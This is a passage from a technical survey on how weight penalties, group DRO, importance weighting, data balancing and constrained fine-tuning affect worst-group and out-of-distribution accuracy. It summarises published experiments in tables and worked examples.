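where n_g is the number of examples in group g, n is the total and L_g is the average loss in the group. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it while the group's loss is high, and multiplies the group's training updates by it. This requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the model later classifies.

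Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned an image network, ResNet-50, and a language model, BERT. With the usual settings, both networks fitted almost every training example. Group DRO minimizes the largest group loss, so it can improve little on ordinary training when the training loss is already close to zero in every group. On CelebA, both methods ended with a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 percent. The networks correctly classified the blond men in the training set but misclassified most new ones.

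A large network can do this by using the spurious feature for most examples and memorising the exceptions. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, using a linear classifier with one reliable feature, one spurious feature and 1,200 features of random noise. With ordinary training, the classifier relied on the spurious feature for the large groups and identified individual examples in the small groups by their noise, which doesn't help it classify new examples.

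Sagawa and colleagues then limited the networks in two ways. They raised the strength λ of the L2 penalty from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Separately, they stopped training early, after one pass through the images instead of 50 or 300, and after three passes through the sentences instead of 20. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

| Data set | Limit | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
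|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Default | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
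| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With group DRO, the penalty more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered average accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. With ordinary training, the same kind of penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 21.3 percent, and on CelebA it lowered worst-group accuracy by three points even though average accuracy rose by one.

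Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths between 0.01 and 10 on MultiNLI, and none gave better worst-group accuracy than no penalty. Early stopping did help. It limits how far the weights can move but doesn't penalize their size, and the short training of the bounded malware detectors limits the weights in the same way.

On Waterbirds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points at default settings, although both networks fitted all the training data. This is an exception to the claim that group DRO changes little at those settings. The argument for that claim requires a loss of exactly zero, which cross-entropy never reaches, and how a network gets close to zero can apparently still affect what it learns.

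### Which examples the model gives up

When a network cannot fit every training example, the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Suppose a penalty leaves two possible networks for CelebA. One has a loss of 2.0 on blond men and 0.1 on everyone else, while the other has a loss of 0.2 on everyone. Blond men make up 0.85 percent of the training data, so the average losses are about 0.12 and 0.20. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it selects the first network. Group DRO minimizes the highest group loss, which is 2.0 for the first network and 0.2 for the second, so it selects the second.

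The training accuracies fit this account. Under the strong penalty, the ordinary network classified only 40.4 percent of the worst group's training images correctly on CelebA, compared with 93.4 percent for group DRO. The penalty also made training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy, because memorising individual images requires large weights. So the penalty helps training accuracy carry over to test images, while the group DRO objective raises accuracy on the worst group, and using the penalty alone may lower accuracy on a rare group. A uniform penalty does not distinguish a bird's features from those of its background, just as it did not favour the reliable feature in the earlier example, where the spurious feature had a larger scale.

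Even with the penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. On Waterbirds, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 percent, and average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 percent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points.

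When Sagawa and colleagues moved from the default to the strong penalty, they also lowered the learning rate η to keep training stable, by a factor of 10 on CelebA and 100 on Waterbirds. The shrinkage per step depends on ηλ, so it rose only a hundredfold on both data sets, although λ rose a thousandfold on CelebA and ten-thousandfold on Waterbirds. The slower training may itself have kept the networks from fitting every example.

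### Why importance weights fade

A simpler alternative to group DRO is importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number, usually larger for rarer groups or classes. It is the standard correction when the proportions in the training data are wrong. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that its effect on deep networks fades as training continues. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with importance weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of one class to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The importance weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data the share of images classified as dogs no longer depended on them. Networks trained with different importance weights gave the same predictions about as often as networks that differed only in their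 random starting points.

A classifier with one feature shows why. Put the positive examples at x = 1 and the negative ones at x = −1, use the score wx + b, and count each positive example v times. The logistic loss is then

v·log(1 + e^(−(w + b))) + log(1 + e^(−(w − b)))

For large w, the best b is about ½·ln v, which puts the decision boundary at

x = −ln v/(2w)

With v = 256, the boundary is at −0.28 when w is 10 and at −0.03 when w is 100. Larger margins always reduce the loss, so w keeps growing, and the boundary approaches the midpoint whatever v is. For linear classifiers in general, the weights converge to the direction with the largest margin, which depends on where the examples are and not on how much each one counts in the loss.

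An L2 penalty stops w from growing and so preserves some of the shift in the boundary. Byrd and Lipton observed this effect with a penalty of 0.001, but not with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The theory in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) gives the same explanation, that early stopping and strong penalties prevent the norm from growing without limit but dropout does not.

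Byrd and Lipton see a practical difficulty in this, because the effect of the importance weights now depends on λ. A developer who has calculated the right weights for a known shift would also need the right λ, which the calculation doesn't provide.

The evidence that a penalty restores the effect of importance weighting is also mixed. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment and again found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect when the classes were equally common. But when one class had up to 16 times as many training images as the other, weighting did not correct the imbalance, with or without the penalty. Vo tried only one penalty strength, so a stronger one might have worked.

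The fading may matter less in normal use than these experiments suggest. A BERT model took over 100 passes through the data to lose the effect of extreme weights, while developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a version of importance weighting that samples every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and the stopping time for both methods. Worst-group accuracy with equal sampling was 88.0 percent on Waterbirds and 83.3 percent on CelebA, three to six points below group DRO. On MultiNLI it was 64.8 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for ordinary training.

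### Balanced data and a better baseline

Groups can be made the same size by discarding examples from the larger ones. This changes which examples the network has to separate, so its effect should not fade. Idrissi and colleagues compared this method with reweighting and group DRO on the same three data sets and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments to be classified as toxic or not. Balancing the groups leaves 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images and 5,548 of the 162,770 CelebA images.

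They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and used worst-group accuracy on held-out data to choose the best combination and when to stop training. They then chose again from only the models with weak limits (a weight decay of 0.0001 and no early stopping). The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over the four data sets.

| Method | Group labels in training | Any limits | Weak limits only |
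|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Classes reweighted | No | 76.2 | 69.7 |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 70.2 |

Without strong weight decay and early stopping, the score barely drops when the groups are cut to equal size, but it drops 12 points when they are reweighted. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton. Choosing from fewer models would lower the best score somewhat anyway, but the small drop with equal-sized groups suggests that this effect is minor. The experiment removes both limits together, so it does not show how much of the drop comes from removing the weight penalty alone.

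Balancing the groups can improve accuracy on the worst group even when it discards 95 percent of the data, because a large group can distort a decision boundary simply by containing more extreme examples. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing can reduce the worst-group error of a support vector machine when extreme values are common enough. On MultiNLI, however, group DRO reached 78.0 percent while every other method, including balancing, stayed below 70. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words are informative for only a small part of that data set, so balancing discards much useful data to remove a mild spurious correlation.

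Their results for ordinary training are harder to reconcile with those of Sagawa and colleagues. Ordinary training reached 85.5 percent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds and 79.7 percent on that of CelebA, whereas Sagawa and colleagues reported 63.7 and 47.8 percent after their own tuning. Group DRO's lead over the stronger baseline is 2 points on Waterbirds and 7 on CelebA, down from 28 and 41.

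The five best ordinary runs on CelebA all used a weight decay of 0.1, the same strength at which the ordinary network of Sagawa and colleagues got only 37.8 percent. The best of the five used a learning rate ten times higher than theirs. A strong penalty therefore does not always sacrifice the rare group under ordinary training, and the drop on Waterbirds to 21.3 percent is best read as specific to its settings. The mechanism explains why such a drop can happen but doesn't establish how common it is.

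### Without group labels

Group labels are expensive, and developers may not know which groups matter. Developers can do without these labels more easily in training than in choosing a model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the average worst-group scores of the seven methods they tested fell by 10 to 24 points. Group DRO lost 15 points, more than its advantage over ordinary training. So a weight penalty tuned for average accuracy can't be relied on to protect the worst group.

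Balancing the classes requires only class labels, but it can fail in long training runs. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, fine-tuned networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly. On CelebA and CivilComments, sampling the rare class more often did not improve worst-group accuracy by the end of training. They attribute this to overfitting on the few repeated examples, and well-chosen early stopping seemed to prevent it.

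Discarding examples from the larger class instead helped on CelebA, because it kept every blond man. It hurt on Waterbirds, because reducing 3,682 landbirds to 1,113 left only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. Combining the two methods, by discarding some of the larger class and resampling the rest, beat either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Other methods infer the groups. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags training images that seem to contradict the spurious correlation and then rebalances the data. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 57.3 to 80.8 percent, while accuracy in the large groups fell by one to two points. This result comes from one run on one data set, and the starting accuracy is far below that of the well-tuned ordinary network of Idrissi and colleagues. In a comparison in *SAGE* (2026), a method called DISC reaches 88.7 percent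 on Waterbirds without using group labels, even to choose the model, while Group DRO with full labels reaches 89.9 percent.

Very small groups make all of these results hard to measure. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), some methods did better with inferred group labels than with the true ones. The study suggests this was probably because the validation data contained two examples per minority group, too few to choose a model by. Worst-group accuracy also covers only the groups someone has defined. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that a network with high worst-group accuracy may still encode the spurious feature in its inner layers, in which case a different shift could bring the problem back.

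### Rare classes and weight norms

Sometimes the rare groups are whole classes. In long-tailed recognition, a few classes have most of the training images and many have only a handful, but the classifier should do equally well on all of them. Researchers test on equal numbers of images from each class, so the class proportions differ between training and testing, which is a label shift.

Alshammari, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-Tailed Recognition via Weight Balancing*, start from the observation that the last layer of a network has a separate set of weights θ_k for each class, and that these grow larger for common classes. A class with larger weights tends to get higher scores, so the network predicts it too often. They counter this with weight decay and with a constraint called MaxNorm, which rescales a class's weights after each step if their L2 norm exceeds a limit δ:

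θ_k ← θ_k · min(1, δ/‖θ_k‖₂)

Unlike a uniform rescaling, this can change decisions, because it lowers the scores of common classes relative to those of rare ones.

Their main tests use a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has 100 times as many training images as the rarest. They first trained the whole network with the ordinary loss. In some versions of the method, they then retrained the last layer with a class-balanced loss, which gives rare classes more weight. The table gives percent accuracy separately for classes with more than 100 training images, 20 to 100, and fewer than 20.

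| Training | Common | Medium | Rare | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 64.1 | 35.8 | 11.4 | 38.4 |
| Tuned weight decay | 76.9 | 44.3 | 12.2 | 46.1 |
| Then class-balanced loss alone | 77.0 | 45.9 | 13.6 | 47.1 |
| Then class-balanced loss and weight decay | 72.8 | 49.7 | 31.8 | 52.4 |
| Then class-balanced loss, weight decay and MaxNorm | 72.6 | 51.9 | 32.6 | 53.4 |

Weight decay alone mainly helps the common classes, and a class-balanced loss alone changes little, but together they more than double accuracy on the rare classes. Sagawa and colleagues found the same interaction, as did Byrd and Lipton. In this setting, retraining the whole last layer takes only minutes.

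However, the gain for rare classes does not require retraining. Training with tuned weight decay and then dividing each class's weights by a power of their norm gave 30.1 percent accuracy on the rare classes and 51.3 percent overall. Alshammari and colleagues list a method that only adjusts each class's score for its frequency at 42.0 percent, but they note that earlier work generally did not tune weight decay. It would be fairer to apply that adjustment to their own network with tuned weight decay.

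The settings for CIFAR-100 were chosen on the same images used to report results, which probably inflates the accuracy of the tuned versions. ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, has separate test images. Tuning weight decay raised overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 38.0 to 48.6 percent, and the complete method reached 53.9 percent. But the network that scored 38.0 percent had no weight decay, and an ordinary network from earlier work had already reached 44.4 percent, so the benefit of tuning is probably closer to four points than to ten.

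How much accuracy the complete method loses on unshifted data depends on how common each class is in that data. If the CIFAR-100 classes kept their training frequencies, the common ones would make up about 81 percent of the images and the rare ones 3 percent. Weighting the table's figures by these frequencies gives an accuracy of roughly 69.9 percent with tuned weight decay alone and 68.1 percent with the complete method. The complete method therefore lowers accuracy by about 1.7 points at the training frequencies, but raises it by 7.3 points on balanced data. The estimate assumes that accuracy is uniform within each of the three bands.

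### Classes that lose while the average rises

A class can lose accuracy without being rare. ImageNet has roughly similar numbers of training images for most of its classes, yet weight decay fails to help some of them, as the first section described for ResNet-50. Using the same test, Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of such classes depends heavily on the network. It was 17.1 percent for DenseNet-121, 30.3 percent for ResNet-50 and 78.8 percent for ConvNeXt-Tiny. The test does not measure how much accuracy a class lost.

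The largest losses that Balestriero and colleagues report come from training on randomly cropped images, a different way of preventing overfitting. Cropping improved average accuracy but lowered accuracy on barn spiders from 68 to 46 percent. Some objects are still recognisable from a small crop, while a crop of others may no longer show what the label names. *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) also reports losses as high as 20 percent for individual ImageNet classes. Such losses can carry over to new tasks. When Balestriero and colleagues identified species by reusing the inner layers of a network trained with cropping, accuracy on one species was 30 percent, compared with 70 percent without cropping.

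In the language models of Pinto and colleagues, weight decay affected accuracy on rare tokens much less than it affected the loss. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy only from 98.80 to 98.71 percent when every distinct token counted equally. The models became less confident about rare tokens but didn't get many more of them wrong, at least on the training text.

One possible remedy is to choose the strength separately for each class. With the best amount of cropping for each class, average accuracy on ImageNet would be 79.4 percent, compared with 77.3 for the best single setting. But when Balestriero and colleagues turned off cropping for only the classes it harmed, those classes still lost accuracy, because the cropped images of the other classes still shaped the shared network. They note that weight decay has the same problem. Applying it only when the network trains on certain classes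 amounts to using a smaller λ for every class. The norm limits of Alshammari and colleagues can affect classes differently because they act on the last layer, where each class has its own weights.

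## Comparisons across many trained models

Most of the cases so far compare one limited model with one unlimited model. If the limited model does better on changed data, it may be a better model in general, because most improvements in accuracy carry over to new sources to some extent. To check for this, researchers train hundreds of models and measure how accuracy on changed data normally rises with accuracy on unchanged data. They can then see whether models trained with a given technique are more accurate on changed data than expected from their accuracy on unchanged data.

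### The line and the models above it

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and evaluated them over 100,000 times. The models ranged from logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests to convolutional networks and vision transformers. They plotted each model as a point, with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and out-of-distribution accuracy on the vertical axis.

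For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line after a rescaling of both axes. The rescaling uses the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. It turns an accuracy of 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 97.7 percent into about 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(out-of-distribution accuracy) = slope · Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + offset

A model's effective robustness is its out-of-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy the line predicts from its in-distribution accuracy. Miller and colleagues credit this measure to earlier work by Taori and colleagues. The table shows three invented models and uses a line with a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.5. Effective robustness is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

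| Model | In-distribution | Value on the line | Out-of-distribution | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.0 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 0 |
| With weight decay | 88.0 | 75.0 | 77.0 | +2.0 |
| Larger, no weight decay | 92.0 | 81.7 | 81.7 | 0 |

Only the model with weight decay has any effective robustness, but it is the least accurate of the three on both kinds of data.

Making a model worse can increase its effective robustness. Miller and colleagues point out that a model that sometimes answers at random ends up above the line. In the example, a two-class model with 98 percent accuracy in-distribution and 94 percent on the changed data is on the line. If it guesses at random on one input in five, its accuracies fall to 88.4 and 85.2 percent. The line predicts only 75.7 percent on the changed data for a model with 88.4 percent in-distribution, so the model now has an effective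 robustness of 9.5 points. A weight limit that lowers in-distribution accuracy could raise effective robustness in the same way, so the measure means little unless researchers also report both accuracies.

### What varying the penalty does

The tightest lines came from test sets that resemble the training data. CIFAR-10.2 is a new set of photographs collected by closely following the CIFAR-10 procedure. Its line had an R² of 0.997 across 1,060 models, where 1 means every point is on the line. The R² was 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog and 0.984 for satellite images from later years, where accuracy was measured in the worst-performing region.

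Miller and colleagues then varied the settings of several kinds of model, including size, regularisation and the optimisation method. This moved the models along the line for CIFAR-10.2 but not off it. Longer training and more training data had the same effect, and the pattern also held for the fog and the satellite images. They did not isolate the effect of weight penalties, but an R² of 0.99 suggests that any separate benefit from them is small. For shifts like these, a penalty that raises or lowers in-distribution accuracy does the same to out-of-distribution accuracy, so developers can choose its strength on ordinary held-out data.

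Photographs from camera traps gave a different result. The iWildCam data set has 129,809 training images from 243 cameras, and the task is to name the species of any animal in the image. The out-of-distribution images come from 48 other cameras. Miller and colleagues measured performance by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. Some networks started from random weights, and others were first trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the camera-trap images.

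Fine-tuned networks with weight decay seemed to lie above the line for those without it, meaning that they tended to do better on new cameras at the same in-distribution score. But the networks with the best scores on both old and new cameras used no weight decay. For networks trained from random weights, the measurements were too noisy to tell whether weight decay affected the line.

These findings are compatible. Effective robustness compares models with the same in-distribution score, and by that measure the networks with weight decay did better. But the networks without weight decay reached higher in-distribution scores than any with it, and this raised their scores on changed data by more than weight decay raised the others'. The invented models in the table above show the same pattern.

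In this case, a network without weight decay is the better choice for new cameras because the best score on them came from such a network. The higher line would matter if someone could raise the in-distribution scores of the networks with weight decay without losing their advantage. Miller and colleagues varied the architecture and the learning rate for every strength of weight decay, and none of the combinations with weight decay produced the best network. The result is not very precise, however, because many species have ten or fewer test images. Weight decay also pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their pretrained values, so the result does not test the effect of staying close to the pretrained model.

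### Noise that rewards a penalty

Miller and colleagues also explain when a penalty should move a model off the line for a good reason. Suppose two equally common classes have average inputs μ and −μ, and each class is normally distributed around its average with covariance matrix Σ. A linear classifier with weights w and no constant term then satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = w·μ / √(wᵀΣw)

If the new data contain independent noise of variance v in every feature, this becomes

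Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = w·μ / √(wᵀΣw + v‖w‖₂²)

Both values depend only on the direction of the weights. If all features vary equally and independently within a class, the noise reduces the right side by the same factor for every classifier. All classifiers then lie on one line, so a penalty cannot move any of them above it. If some features vary much less than others, classifiers that depend on those features lose more.

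In a numerical example of this effect, the first feature has a class average of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a class average of ±0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The second feature is more reliable than the first until noise with a variance of 1 obscures it. For unlimited training data, the table gives the direction of the ridge regression weights and the resulting accuracies.

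| Penalty λ | Direction of the weights | Accuracy without noise (%) | Accuracy with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 20) | 98.7 | 59.8 |
| 0.1 | (1, 2) | 91.5 | 71.6 |
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | 86.0 | 76.9 |

The best penalty for the noisy data is 1, the variance of the noise, as in the earlier regression example with measurement error. Here the penalty makes the classifier more accurate on the new data but lowers its accuracy on the old data by almost 13 points. In a simulation with 500 features, Miller and colleagues likewise found that the linear models that did well on noisy data were those with stronger L2 penalties. Logistic regression with an L1 penalty did not do well.

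Real images show part of this pattern. When Miller and colleagues added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel value of the CIFAR-10 test images, the R² of the linear fit was only 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, it was 0.93. This supports their explanation of when the linear relationship fails, but it doesn't show that the networks above the line had stronger penalties.

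### Ordinary training as a baseline

If accuracy on changed data mostly follows ordinary accuracy, special methods for distribution shift should do little better than well-tuned ordinary training. DomainBed, a benchmark that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published in 2021, tests this on collections of images in several styles or from several sources. Developers train a model on all but one style or source and test it on the one left out. *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection* (Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues, 2023) compares DomainBed's results for ResNet-50 with its own results for larger pretrained networks. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy in percent.

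| Data set | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, best special method | Larger network, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 88.1 | 89.1 | 96.7 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) | 62.7 | 64.7 | 87.4 |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 58.4 | 59.5 | 77.8 |
| VLCS (four collections of photos) | 76.4 | 77.5 | 82.2 |

The best special method beat ordinary training by only one or two points, and this probably overstates the benefit, because it is the best of several results on each data set. Replacing the network gained between 5 and 23 points more. The larger networks had also learned from a larger version of ImageNet, so size alone does not explain the gain. Still, a developer with a limited budget may gain more from replacing ResNet-50 than from tuning its weight penalty.

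Naganuma and colleagues fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks with weight decay of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. Stronger weight decay lowered out-of-distribution accuracy on PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet but raised it on VLCS. They suggest that this is because VLCS combines similar photographs, while the other three combine visually distinct styles. If so, weight decay helps with the milder shift and hurts with the larger ones, the opposite of what a defence should do. But VLCS is a single data set, and its results are noisy. When only the random seed changed, out-of-distribution accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.3 to 2.1 points for each of the three ResNets.

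For the four networks examined in detail, a weight decay of 0.0001 gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on both kinds of data, whatever the learning rate. Any gain on VLCS from stronger weight decay was therefore probably small for these networks. Since 0.0001 was the weakest setting tried, weaker weight decay, or none, might have done better. The paper also states that stronger weight decay improved calibration on the new data, but its appendix reports no clear trend.

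A much smaller study did include a weight decay of zero. In *Robust Generalization Strategies for Morpheme Glossing in an Endangered Language Documentation Context*, Ginn and Palmer (2023) trained a small language model to label the grammatical parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. The training texts were stories and histories, and the out-of-distribution texts were personal anecdotes and advice. Without weight decay, the model correctly labelled 84.5 percent of the word parts in new stories and histories, and 74.6 percent in the anecdotes and advice. The table gives the change from these figures in percentage points.

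| Weight decay | Change in in-distribution accuracy | Change in out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

This comparison reports both accuracies across a range of strengths, as the first section called for. Weight decay caused essentially no loss of accuracy, but it also brought little benefit. The best setting gained half a point on the new genres and half a point on a separate test set. The two weakest settings did slightly worse than no weight decay, so the trend is not smooth, and differences this small could easily change with another random seed.

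### When the two accuracies move in opposite directions

Miller and colleagues found no linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting breast cancer. Its out-of-distribution test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Among networks with 95 percent in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the new hospital's images ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

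In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at this data set. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, further training raised in-distribution accuracy slightly and lowered accuracy at the new hospital.

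The in-distribution differences were small, so they also trained last layers with an added term that pushes the layers to use different features. This produced a much wider range of classifiers. For some networks, accuracy on the new hospital first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell, so the best classifier for the new hospital was not the best one for the old hospitals.

The likely cause is a spurious feature. Teney and colleagues prove for linear regression that adding such a feature lowers the error on the training source but raises it on the new source if the feature's behaviour changes enough. In the earlier drug-dose example, least squares likewise did best in the old hospitals and worst after a large change in dosing.

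The researchers found a trade-off between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on changed data in four of five further data sets, though its strength varied. It was clear in Waterbirds and in a collection of research abstracts from different periods, and also visible in fine-tuned models on CivilComments. In yearbook portraits from different decades, the two accuracies mostly rose together, but there was a small trade-off among the most accurate models. In the hospital readmission data, the two accuracies mostly rose together without a meaningful trade-off.

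Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse patterns because of how they chose their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the last layers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. This objection is weaker against Miller and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, because they measured their networks after every pass and still found them on the line. However, a line fitted over a wide range of accuracies can have a high R² even if the relation reverses among the few best models, which are the ones a developer chooses from.

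The disagreement matters for choosing a penalty. Developers usually have no labelled data from the new source, so they pick the strength that gives the best in-distribution accuracy. This is the right choice when accuracy on the new data rises with in-distribution accuracy, but it is systematically wrong when the two move in opposite directions. In the noise example above, it leads to a penalty of zero, which gives 59.8 percent accuracy on the new data when 76.9 percent was possible. Idrissi and colleagues ran into the same problem in practice, losing worst-group accuracy when they chose settings by average accuracy.

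Teney and colleagues did not vary weight penalties, so their results do not show directly that this procedure picks the wrong penalty. The closest evidence comes from the number of training passes, since stopping early also limits how far the weights move. But Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds results for ordinary training showed that early stopping does not always help.

They advise tracking performance on several distributions instead of one. A developer with data from several hospitals could leave one out of training and choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy on that hospital's data. This works only if the next hospital differs from the training hospitals in a similar way to the one left out. If developers know what change to expect, as with the detector distortions at LHCb, they can simulate it.

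### Rules that agree in training and differ elsewhere

In-distribution accuracy gives no guidance at all when every candidate model is nearly perfect. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, created this situation with 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each one learned to classify strings of up to 40 opening and closing brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly:

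- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: the counts are equal and, reading from the left, there are never more closing brackets than opening ones.

Every true training example, such as `(())`, satisfied both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, and every false one, such as `((()`, satisfied neither. The out-of-distribution strings, such as `)(`, had equal counts but were not properly nested, so the two rules gave opposite answers. Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01, using 15 combinations of random seeds per configuration. Every network reached at least 99 percent accuracy on new strings like those in training.

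Weight decay changed which rule the networks followed, but its effect depended on their depth. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay counted brackets. Of the 30 trained without it, 18 used a cruder rule on the out-of-distribution strings, answering "true" whenever the first bracket was an opening one. They could not have used this rule on the training data, where it misclassifies half of the false examples. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that weight decay removes such remnants.

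Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to follow the nesting rule and three-layer networks more likely to count. At each depth, the networks with weight decay also tended to behave more alike. These results support the idea that a penalty favours simpler or more systematic rules, but not the idea that one can predict which rule it will favour.

The favoured rule also need not be the correct one. Li and colleagues score the out-of-distribution answers by the nesting rule, but counting fits the training data equally well. Weight decay helps a two-layer network and harms a three-layer one if the developer wants nesting, and does the reverse if the developer wants counting. Tuning on data from the training source could not reveal whether weight decay helps or harms, because both rules score perfectly on that data.

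The experiment also shows that chance can easily affect a comparison between single models. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the training examples often changed out-of-distribution accuracy by ten points or more, and in the most extreme cases by over 90 points.

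## Fine-tuning that stays close to the pretrained weights

In the DomainBed comparison, switching to a larger pretrained network improved accuracy on changed data far more than any special training method did. But developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network, which means they continue training it on data for their own task. This can damage the features that made the network robust.

The standard example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without fine-tuning, by comparing how well the image fits "a photo of a fox" and "a photo of a dog". *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning a version called ViT-B/16 on ImageNet raised its accuracy there from 68.3 to 81.3 percent. Accuracy also rose from 61.9 to 71.7 percent on ImageNet-V2,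 a newer set of similar photographs. But it fell from 77.7 to 71.3 percent on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects in paintings, sculptures and other renditions. It also fell from 50.0 to 44.5 percent on ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs.

Morelli and colleagues also examined CLIP's internal features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates each image's representation by combining a few entries from a large dictionary. Some entries correspond to recognisable things, such as ladders or red paint. Only 19 percent of the entries that CLIP had used were still in use after fine-tuning. The true loss may be smaller, because the dictionary fits the fine-tuned network very poorly, and some features may have changed form without disappearing.

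Ordinary weight decay doesn't prevent this loss of features and can cause it. Suppose a linear classifier has pretrained weights of (2, 2), and the second feature is zero in all the fine-tuning data. The training loss then doesn't depend on the second weight, so weight decay shrinks it towards zero, and the classifier loses a feature that may be useful on other data. A penalty on the distance from (2, 2) keeps the second weight at 2. Fine-tuning with no penalty would also leave it at 2, but in a deep network many features share weights, so learning a new task can also alter features that the task doesn't need.

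### Penalties, projections and averages

The simplest penalty of this kind is L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point". If θ₀ is the set of pretrained weights, training minimises

loss(θ) + (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖₂²

With θ₀ = 0 this is an ordinary L2 penalty. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, use a version that works like weight decay. Each training step first moves the weights to θ̃ as usual, then pulls them part of the way back:

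θ ← θ̃ − ηλ(θ̃ − θ₀)

where η is the learning rate.

The corresponding hard limit is a ball of radius γ around the pretrained weights. If a step ends outside the ball, a projection moves the weights back to its surface:

θ ← θ₀ + (γ/‖θ̃ − θ₀‖₂)·(θ̃ − θ₀)

A layer at a distance of 2.5, with a radius of 2, keeps 80 percent of its displacement.

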